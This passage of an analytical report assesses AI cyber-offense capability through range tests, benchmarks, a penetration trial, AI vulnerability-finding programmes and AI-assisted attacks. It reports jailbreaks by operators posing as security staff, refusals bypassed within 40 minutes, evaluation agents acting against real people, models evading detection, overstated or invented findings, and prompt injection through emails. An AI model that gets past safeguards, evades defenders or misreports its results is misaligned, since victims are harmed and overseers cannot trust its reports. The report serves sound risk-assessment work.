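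How the models got in may matter more than how often they did. AISI describes them as carrying out original security research. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because known techniques were enough to get through those weak networks. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same obstacles on Zero Energy and didn't get past them, so the Astra models seem to have an ability that Sol lacked or rarely used.

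Twelve successes in twelve runs also suggest high reliability. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect record over 12 runs would happen less than 5% of the time. This applies only to Zero Energy, the network used in all twelve runs.

### How far the Zero Energy result extends

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. OpenAI says it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access. These safeguards seriously limit the misuse claim as long as they hold. They matter less to the loss-of-control claim, because the model still has the skill.

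A setup error also made the test easier than AISI had intended, by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the network's outer edge. The models still had no login details, but AISI says that they in effect began with a foothold. The result shows that they could take over the network from inside, but not whether they could have broken in. Real attackers often get a foothold by other means, such as a stolen password or a deceptive email, so the part of the attack that AISI tested is still important. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately.

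The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limit. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI was investigating alarms and removing intruders. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent more than 15 hours on the network, which is a long time to go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of finding and removing the intruder. A 15.4-hour run would then escape detection about 20% of the time. A 42.6-hour run, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would escape about 1% of the time, and a 5.3-hour run about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed only saved money in AISI's test, but it could determine whether an attack succeeds against active defenders.

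The network differed from a real company's in smaller ways too. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored login details because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked updates issued since September. Both helped the models. The range was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a real organisation. This could have helped or hindered the models, because a small network takes less time to explore, but an attacker on a real network may have easier ways in, such as tricking employees or exploiting known flaws in old equipment.

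AISI replies that readers should treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results, and a test that a model passes every time can't measure how much more it could do. AISI is right about the models' skill, but they might do worse against a real company, because the missing defenders and the setup error both made success easier. AISI also says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, and a later section examines that threshold.

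The models had no internet access during the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents took actions against real people in an incident reported in August. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

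### Longer operations without better evasion

Irregular provides a second comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its CyScenarioBench consists of ten long operations in which an agent has to plan an attack, adapt it and recover from setbacks. The average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra, which solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If the scenarios count equally, Astra succeeded about two-thirds of the time on the nine it solved. That is far less consistent than its perfect record on Zero Energy, so results from a single network are not enough to judge reliability.

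Irregular also gave both models 22 shorter challenges. In simulated network attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. In evasion, which means getting past security tools or avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must have been evasion tests because it scored 100% in the other categories.

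This is the best public evidence that evasion can lag behind the rest of an AI's hacking skill. The model became twice as good at long operations but hardly improved at staying hidden. The finding is tentative, since evasion was only one of three groups among 22 challenges, and its average could stay the same if Astra got better at some tasks and worse at others. But it fits how developers train models. A program can easily check whether an exploit worked, but checking whether a competent defender would have noticed it requires a realistic defender.

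Irregular concluded from separate tests on real products (see the next section) that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. However, Astra took over Zero Energy every time, and AISI calls that target hardened. The two organisations evidently use "hardened" for different levels of protection, and Zero Energy had one standard Windows protection switched off.

### Decoys, defences and opponents

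Tests with defences go back at least to 2025. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on increasingly realistic targets. The first were single machines with a known flaw. The next were networks that mixed flawed and sound machines, then chains in which the agent had to use one machine to reach the next, and finally flawed websites behind a firewall that blocks suspicious requests.

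The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41% on single machines, 26% on mixed networks and 27% on chains. Every model scored zero against the firewalls, even with five attempts at each challenge. Several models could exploit a particular flaw on a lone machine, but none could when the vulnerable machine was placed among secure ones.

Liu, Huang and colleagues concluded that current models did not yet pose a general hacking threat. That was a reasonable reading of the scores, but it slightly understated the threat from the best models of the time, because the seven tested included lighter ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The firewalls were also up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses, so an agent had to discover a new way past them within 150 steps. A year later the Astra models were doing original research of roughly that kind on Zero Energy. The zero scores are now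 mainly of historical interest, but newer tests have also found that models do worse on whole networks than on single machines.

Liu, Dai and colleagues built eight simulated company networks for *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), with 156 machines in total. Of these, 43 were part of a route to the goal and the other 113 were decoys. Some networks had antivirus software, some restarted machines during the attack so that a careless intruder would lose access, and some had an AI agent as a defender, which reacted to noisy scans or repeated failed logins.

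GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems, solving 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks. It solved 43.9% at least once in three attempts, so luck made a considerable difference. In one attempt it failed to break into a server with a ready-made tool, and in another it wrote its own exploit and got in. When the researchers supplied a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, the average rose to 46.3%. Agents still failed more often than not with this information, so finding the flaws was only part of the difficulty.

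Some failures came from poor judgement. Agents spent a lot of effort on machines that had no weakness, where an experienced intruder would first have considered which machines were likely to be useful. In another case, agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for passwords, so they never found the route to the next system. These failures partly support the argument that strategy is a separate skill from hacking, though each task was limited to two hours and 500 steps. Zero Energy shows how much a longer run can achieve, at least with a stronger model.

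When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, the agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots, fake systems that exist to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. The NCSC had similarly said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

Part of this noise may come from how evaluators test models. Alarms carried no penalty on AISI's early ranges, so an agent had no reason to be careful. A person using the same model could tell it to work slowly and quietly. Irregular's evasion scores suggest that this instruction would only partly work, at least for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published a comparable score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at evasion because models are improving quickly, even over a few months.

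An opponent who adapts is harder to beat than software that follows fixed rules. In an attack-defence contest, a flaw that can be exploited in the first hour may be gone by the second because the other side can repair it. DARPA's 2016 contest worked like this, but its narrow competitors are a poor guide to how language models would fare against a security team. The simulated defender in *AgentCyberRange* is a more relevant step towards testing models against opponents who adapt. AISI has said it plans to add active defences to its own ranges.

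### Whether puzzle scores predicted range results

In the spring of 2026, CTF scores separated the models that could finish The Last Ones from those that couldn't, but they didn't reliably rank the leaders. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average scores on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The first two finished The Last Ones in some of their runs, while GPT-5.4 had never finished it. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks and slightly worse on The Last Ones, but both gaps are small enough to be chance.

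Puzzle scores also made the range look easier than it was. AISI's longest self-contained tasks take human experts between 8 and 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of them every time. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours, less than twice as long as the longest of those tasks. Yet even the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in only six runs out of ten, despite a limit of 100 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. This drop is larger than one would expect from the extra length alone, so finding a way through a network of many machines seems to add its own difficulty.

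GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are the best pair for checking this with later models, because evaluators ran both on so many tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's short network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's short vulnerability tasks | 85% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | No success | 11 of 11 completed runs |

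Astra's lead over Sol was much larger on whole attacks than the first two rows would suggest. It was about twice as good on CyScenarioBench, and on Zero Energy it succeeded every time while Sol always failed. The short tasks were too easy to show the difference. ExploitGym had plenty of room for higher scores but still showed only a modest gap, perhaps because the agent is given a vulnerability and only has to produce the exploit.

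Scores on Sandbox Bench were the clearest early sign of how the models would perform on Zero Energy. Almost all of its challenges required the agent to find and exploit an unknown flaw, which is closer to what the models had to do on Zero Energy. This could be a coincidence, since only two models were compared, but it suggests that evaluators who want to predict whole attacks from short tasks should choose tasks that require the agent to find the flaw, and should replace them before the best models solve them all.

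## Authorised trials on real software and live networks

Some organisations let outsiders attack the systems they use, so that they can repair any flaws the outsiders find. Unlike systems built for testing, these contain an unknown number of flaws. In 2025 an AI agent beat nine of ten professionals in a trial of this kind on a university's network. Newer models have found thousands of flaws in widely used software, many more than volunteer maintainers have fixed.

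### Professionals and agents on one network

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems and report the flaws. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to ten security professionals and several AI agents. The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The university scanned it for known flaws every month and had strict rules about installing updates. All participants started with the limited access of a student login.

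The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising language model assigns tasks to a changing set of helpers and a separate module checks each finding before reporting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Of the other developers' agents, two refused the task and one got stuck during reconnaissance.

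Participants earned points for each valid flaw based on how hard it was to find and exploit, plus one to eight points for how serious it was. If they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it, they earned a fifth fewer points than they would have for exploiting it.

| | Place among the 15 that scored | Score | Valid reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | About $60 |
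| ARTEMIS, several models | 2nd | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7th | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex | 11th | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | – |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent | 15th | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | – |

The version of ARTEMIS that placed second, ahead of nine professionals, cost about as much per hour as a professional. A different, cheaper version finished in the middle of the field.

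Second place depends little on the scoring formula. The same version would also have come second on seriousness alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid flaws. The result isn't superhuman, since one person did better and the ten people weren't chosen as the best in the world. The trial used one network and ran each version once, so the exact places could easily have been different.

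ARTEMIS made false reports much more often than the professionals. Seven of the 22 reports from its two versions were false, compared with two of the 71 from the ten people. In one case it tried a default password, received a response that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in. But the site had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed.

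Because ARTEMIS works without a screen, it also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. Working without a screen helped on another machine, an old server whose web page modern browsers could not load. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS reached the server from the command line and got in.

The software around the model mattered far more on the university's network than on puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in the simpler CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the network, GPT-5 came seventh in ARTEMIS and last in CyAgent, a gap that the Cybench scores would not have predicted.

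ARTEMIS missed flaws mostly because it did not recognise where to look. When the researchers gave it hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It also tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals used one flaw to get further into the network.

The models in this trial are now old. Mythos Preview saturated Cybench a few months later. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that scores on CyberGym, where a model must crash a real program using a description of a flaw in it, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks claimed leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but this is a customer's estimate and a much looser comparison than the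 university trial. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). An agent built on any of these models would very probably do better on the same network.

### What permission removes

The university's IT staff knew about the trial. When security software flagged a participant's actions, staff manually approved them, although they would normally have blocked them. Participants therefore did not need to avoid detection, and ARTEMIS could have up to eight helpers probing different machines at once. An intruder who did that on a closely monitored network might be caught and blocked within ten hours.

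There was also no hostile defender, because the staff monitored the network mainly to prevent accidents. The university had promised participants legal protection if they kept to its rules. A criminal has to spend time hiding where an attack comes from, and may decide that some targets aren't worth the risk of prison. Someone who uses an AI agent to carry out the attack faces the same legal risk.

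The rules also banned deceptive emails, anything that might interrupt a service, and permanent damage to data, all of which real attackers use. Ten hours is also short, since most penetration tests last a week or two. The trial could therefore understate what an agent would do if criminals used it, although the lack of resistance probably matters more.

Permission makes much less difference when the target is a product. An attacker can download a program or buy a phone and look for flaws at home, where the maker cannot notice. The attacker risks detection and faces defenders only when using an exploit on somebody else's system. Tests on products therefore measure the search for flaws fairly realistically, but not the attack that might follow.

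### FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has a goal that the evaluators can check, but Irregular does not plant a flaw or plan a route to the goal. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known vulnerability if the model can exploit it in a realistic setup.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
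|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Its successful runs would also have cost much less at the same token prices, so it wasn't simply searching for longer.

Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and below the top tier they don't match the models' results. Sol did about equally well on easy and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones. The complete failure in the Elite tier fits Irregular's view that Astra can't yet break fully hardened targets, but a real product may also have no usable flaw, in which case no attacker could have solved the challenge.

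Astra's zero-days included flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The database flaw was the most serious because it let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. The browser flaw would not have been enough for a real attack, since Irregular had switched off one of the browser's layers of protection and an attacker would need a second flaw to get through it. The mobile flaw let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. All three are real discoveries, but they differ greatly in how much harm they could do, and a count of solved challenges does not reflect that difference.

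### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their software within a month. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, rated 400 of them high or critical in severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

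Some of the flaws were clearly dangerous. Mythos Preview found one in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic wants its model to look good, so public records are a useful check on its claims. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The true rise may have been larger, because flaws often take time to appear in public records.

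But spending on the search rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. If flaws turn up at a steady rate per dollar, spending 3.6 times as much will find 3.6 times as many with the same model. In practice the easy flaws run out first, so finding 3.6 times as many would take an even larger increase in spending. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for the search. To separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

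There is some evidence that older models could have found the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of them. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the vulnerabilities unaided.

The confound matters a lot for judging Mythos Preview and less for judging the danger. If the extra money explains most of the rise, cheaper models that anyone can use are already good at finding serious flaws, and an attacker doesn't need the restricted one. That would be worse for defenders than a large improvement in a single model that Anthropic can withhold.

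Later records will be harder to compare with these. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used to group certain flaws it found itself under one public record and now publishes a separate record for each. They also warn that companies don't have to record flaws they find in their own products, so the number of records is an unreliable measure of security.

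### Firefox and curl

Mozilla had one of the most impressive results. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not discovered any new classes of vulnerability. On that assessment, the model's advantage over those researchers would be that a company can run many copies of it, whereas elite researchers are scarce.

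The result for curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices, was much more modest. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, describes it in his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). In May he received a report on about 178,000 lines of curl's code with five vulnerabilities that the model had labelled "confirmed". After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty other bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing".

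curl is an unusually hard place to find anything. Specialists had audited it repeatedly, and over the previous eight to ten months other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Stenberg himself thinks that any project that hasn't yet used such tools will probably find a huge number of flaws. His experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview was not far better than its rivals at finding flaws in well-checked code, but most of the world's software has had much less attention than curl.

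The model also missed flaws in curl, so a clean report from one leading model is poor evidence that a program is safe. In late August Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's security tool could find any more flaws in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days AISLE's system had found six that curl later published. That is the company's own account, but *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) confirms that AISLE has found more published vulnerabilities in curl than anyone else, 35 in about a year. Stenberg gives part of the credit to the skilled people who work with the tool.

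By mid-November the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, his blog archive. Hardly any recent ones have been serious. In May, Stenberg noted that curl had last published a high-severity flaw in October 2023. He complains that many AI-found flaws depend on odd combinations of settings that nobody would use. But Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, so a low rating for each flaw isn't always reassuring.

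### Flaws waiting for a fix

Glasswing also showed how slowly people fix the flaws AI finds. Besides helping its partners, Anthropic searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Before reporting a flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduces it, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

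Anthropic lists some of its findings in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted the entries as of 2 November, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the totals.

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
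| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls these numbers damning, noting that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but marked only 15 more as fixed.

Anthropic's dashboard shows more fixes than Garrity's figures do. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the two. The dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, up from 421 in September, including cases where they never answered the report. By this count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws in the period for which VulnCheck counted 15. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review with an advertisement. But even 208 fixes is one for every 57 new candidates, so the backlog is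 growing by either count.

Many of the candidates won't turn out to matter. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are real, but this figure covers only the 6,376 that outside firms had checked, about 17% of the total. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. The model also overstates how serious its findings are. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

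In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanning service, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that curl signed up and received an automated email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the last report would have created the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the rejections.

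Of the 45 reports, 41 described real faults, but someone still had to read them all, and Stenberg considers them too long. Since late October, curl has handled minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before most users have the fix.

Organisations that own their code can fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in its code, and Anthropic says its business customers patched over 2,100 in three weeks with an ordinary public model. Open-source maintainers are often unpaid, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs its own small search, verifies every flaw first, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported.

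An attacker doesn't have this bottleneck. One working exploit may be enough, and the attacker can confirm the flaw is real just by running it. VulnCheck found signs of attackers using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. That is reassuring about those 442, but a defender found them and made them public, usually with a fix, so the figure doesn't show how many others attackers have found with similar models and kept secret.

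## Attacks by people using AI

Criminals and governments use AI agents to break into real organisations, and they began doing so much more often in autumn 2026. Investigators have mostly found these attackers using old weaknesses and widely available tools. AI has made attacks faster and cheaper, but no reported attack comes near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

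In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

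The group had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be employees of legitimate security firms. Claude then scouted networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen login details on other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude relied overwhelmingly on security tools that anyone can download.

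Anthropic estimated from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the systems behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

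The 80–90% figure measures the share of the work the AI did, not how much each part mattered. People spent those few minutes on the kind of strategic decision that sceptics expect a hacking AI to make badly. The campaign is therefore good evidence for the misuse claim, in which people supply the strategy, but much weaker evidence that an AI could run such a campaign by itself.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. ARTEMIS made a similar error on the university network when it reported a failed login as successful. Claude's operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A government with trained staff can easily do this checking, but a beginner may not know how.

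Almost all public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see what Claude did but not what the group did without it. If "a handful" of successful break-ins means five, the group broke into about one in six of its targets. Nobody knows how many the same people would have broken into without AI.

*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by Jiwon Lim for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a less automated attack in which one capable person breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025–2026. The operator directed every stage but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to scout hundreds of servers and refine exploits. Claude refused at first, but the operator got past the refusals in only 40 minutes.

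These cases were still unusual. By late 2025, the best Cybench score had risen from 10% to 82% in under two years, but there had been no wave of automated break-ins. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* argued that this was because models handled single steps well but lost track of long operations. They lost information they had gathered about a network, or continued with a plan that had failed. Irregular warned against relying on these weaknesses to last, and the 2026 results on cyber ranges suggest that they are now much smaller.

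### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using programs built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents operate ordinary hacking tools. These agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, adjust immediately when something fails, and cost little to run in large numbers.

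The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. But an agent can now find in minutes an exposed access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others left intruders with a foothold.

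Attackers used Artex, a free testing tool released in July, more than any other program. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news reports, says that attackers were abusing it within weeks. Artex disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a search of web records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers, but it does show that the removal did little to stop the tool spreading.

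The FBI's public warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), says that attackers have used AI since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) says that a presidential order requires the term, and that the FBI named neither victims nor culprits. The FBI also gave no number of incidents. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

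An August warning from US agencies is more relevant to physical harm. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes unidentified attackers who used AI-written programs against Siemens industrial controllers, which run equipment such as pumps in the energy, water and farming industries. The agencies called this an active threat that could damage equipment and cause accidents, though the activity they described was reconnaissance and tool-building, not sabotage.

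The most striking numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. The commission received 2,094 reports of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, gives 830 reports for the first 16 days of October, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The rate therefore rose from about 10 reports a day in September to about 52 in October.

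The leaks exposed the data of 260 million people, a total roughly twice Japan's population because it counts a person once for every leak that included them. The total excludes leaks from financial and telecommunications companies, so the number of incidents is probably higher than the commission's figures.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The Japanese figures count leaks whether or not the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the leaks are thought to involve AI. A victim can see what arrived at its own servers, but usually not the computer that sent it. The signs of AI that the FBI lists, such as very fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests, are useful but not conclusive, because conventional software also works fast and a patient attacker could slow an AI down. Attackers can also change the identifying labels that their tools leave in a victim's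 records.

CSIS adds that AI weakens other clues. Investigators have long recognised hacking groups by their coding habits, grammar and working hours, which become less distinctive when a language model writes the code and emails.

The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of break-ins. When an attacker breaks into a company that stores data for others, each of its customers may have a leak to report. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on one provider, Plaid, that led to data breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between 1 April and 16 October. A private survey found that breaches at such providers rose from under 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November, so some of Japan's increase may come from attackers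 shifting to these providers.

Statistics that do mention AI can overstate its effect. CSIS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. A gang that started drafting its emails with ChatGPT but otherwise carried on as before could fall into that category, and all its attacks would then add to the total.

The best evidence of AI's role in an attack comes from an AI company's own records. Anthropic used its records to estimate how much of the work in the espionage campaign AI did. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, the company that made the model has no such records.

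AI is still probably a major cause of the autumn rise. British and American agencies independently described the same tool in real incidents, and the timing of the rise fits the tool's release in July. But the public figures don't show what share of the rise would have happened without AI.

### The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit

Attackers do not seem to be using AI to exploit every newly discovered flaw. The share of published vulnerabilities that they exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even as the number published has risen sharply. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI.

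If attackers exploit a constant share of published flaws, doubling the number of published flaws doubles the number exploited. The detailed figures are somewhat better than that, because the share has fallen. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts it at 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when the company found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws. Cisco's security researchers compared published flaws with the US government's list of those that attackers have used. Hinton (2026) reports their results in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Published flaws rose 105% in a year and additions to the list rose 37%, so the exploited share fell by about a third.

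The share of published flaws that are exploited has fallen partly because more organisations are now allowed to issue official numbers for flaws, which raises the published total even if software is no less safe. For this reason Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, shows the two counts side by side rather than as a ratio. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes the surge to changes in reporting as well as to AI. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide than the share, and it has risen, though far less than the number of flaws found.

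Attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. According to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026), a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than attack. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

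The exploited share also leaves out much of what happened in the autumn. It could stay at 1.4% indefinitely while the number of break-ins multiplied, because it counts flaws rather than victims. A flaw that attackers use against ten thousand companies counts once. Many intruders also don't need a software flaw, because they log in with a stolen password or a forgotten key. CSIS cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that weaknesses of this kind played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations.

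### Attacks that need little hacking skill

AI can also help people who get inside a company without breaking in. CSIS describes North Korean operatives who take remote jobs at Western technology firms under false names. They use AI to create fake identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and keep up with three or four jobs at once. CSIS attributes about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 to these operations. A model's CTF score is a poor guide to its usefulness for this kind of fraud.

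Companies that adopt AI can also give attackers new ways in. The FBI warned in December that outsiders can hide instructions in an email or invoice to trick a company's AI tool into doing something unauthorised. It advised that no system that reads such material should be able to make payments without a person's approval. An attacker could exploit a careless setup without a model that can solve any CTF tasks.

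### Open-weight models

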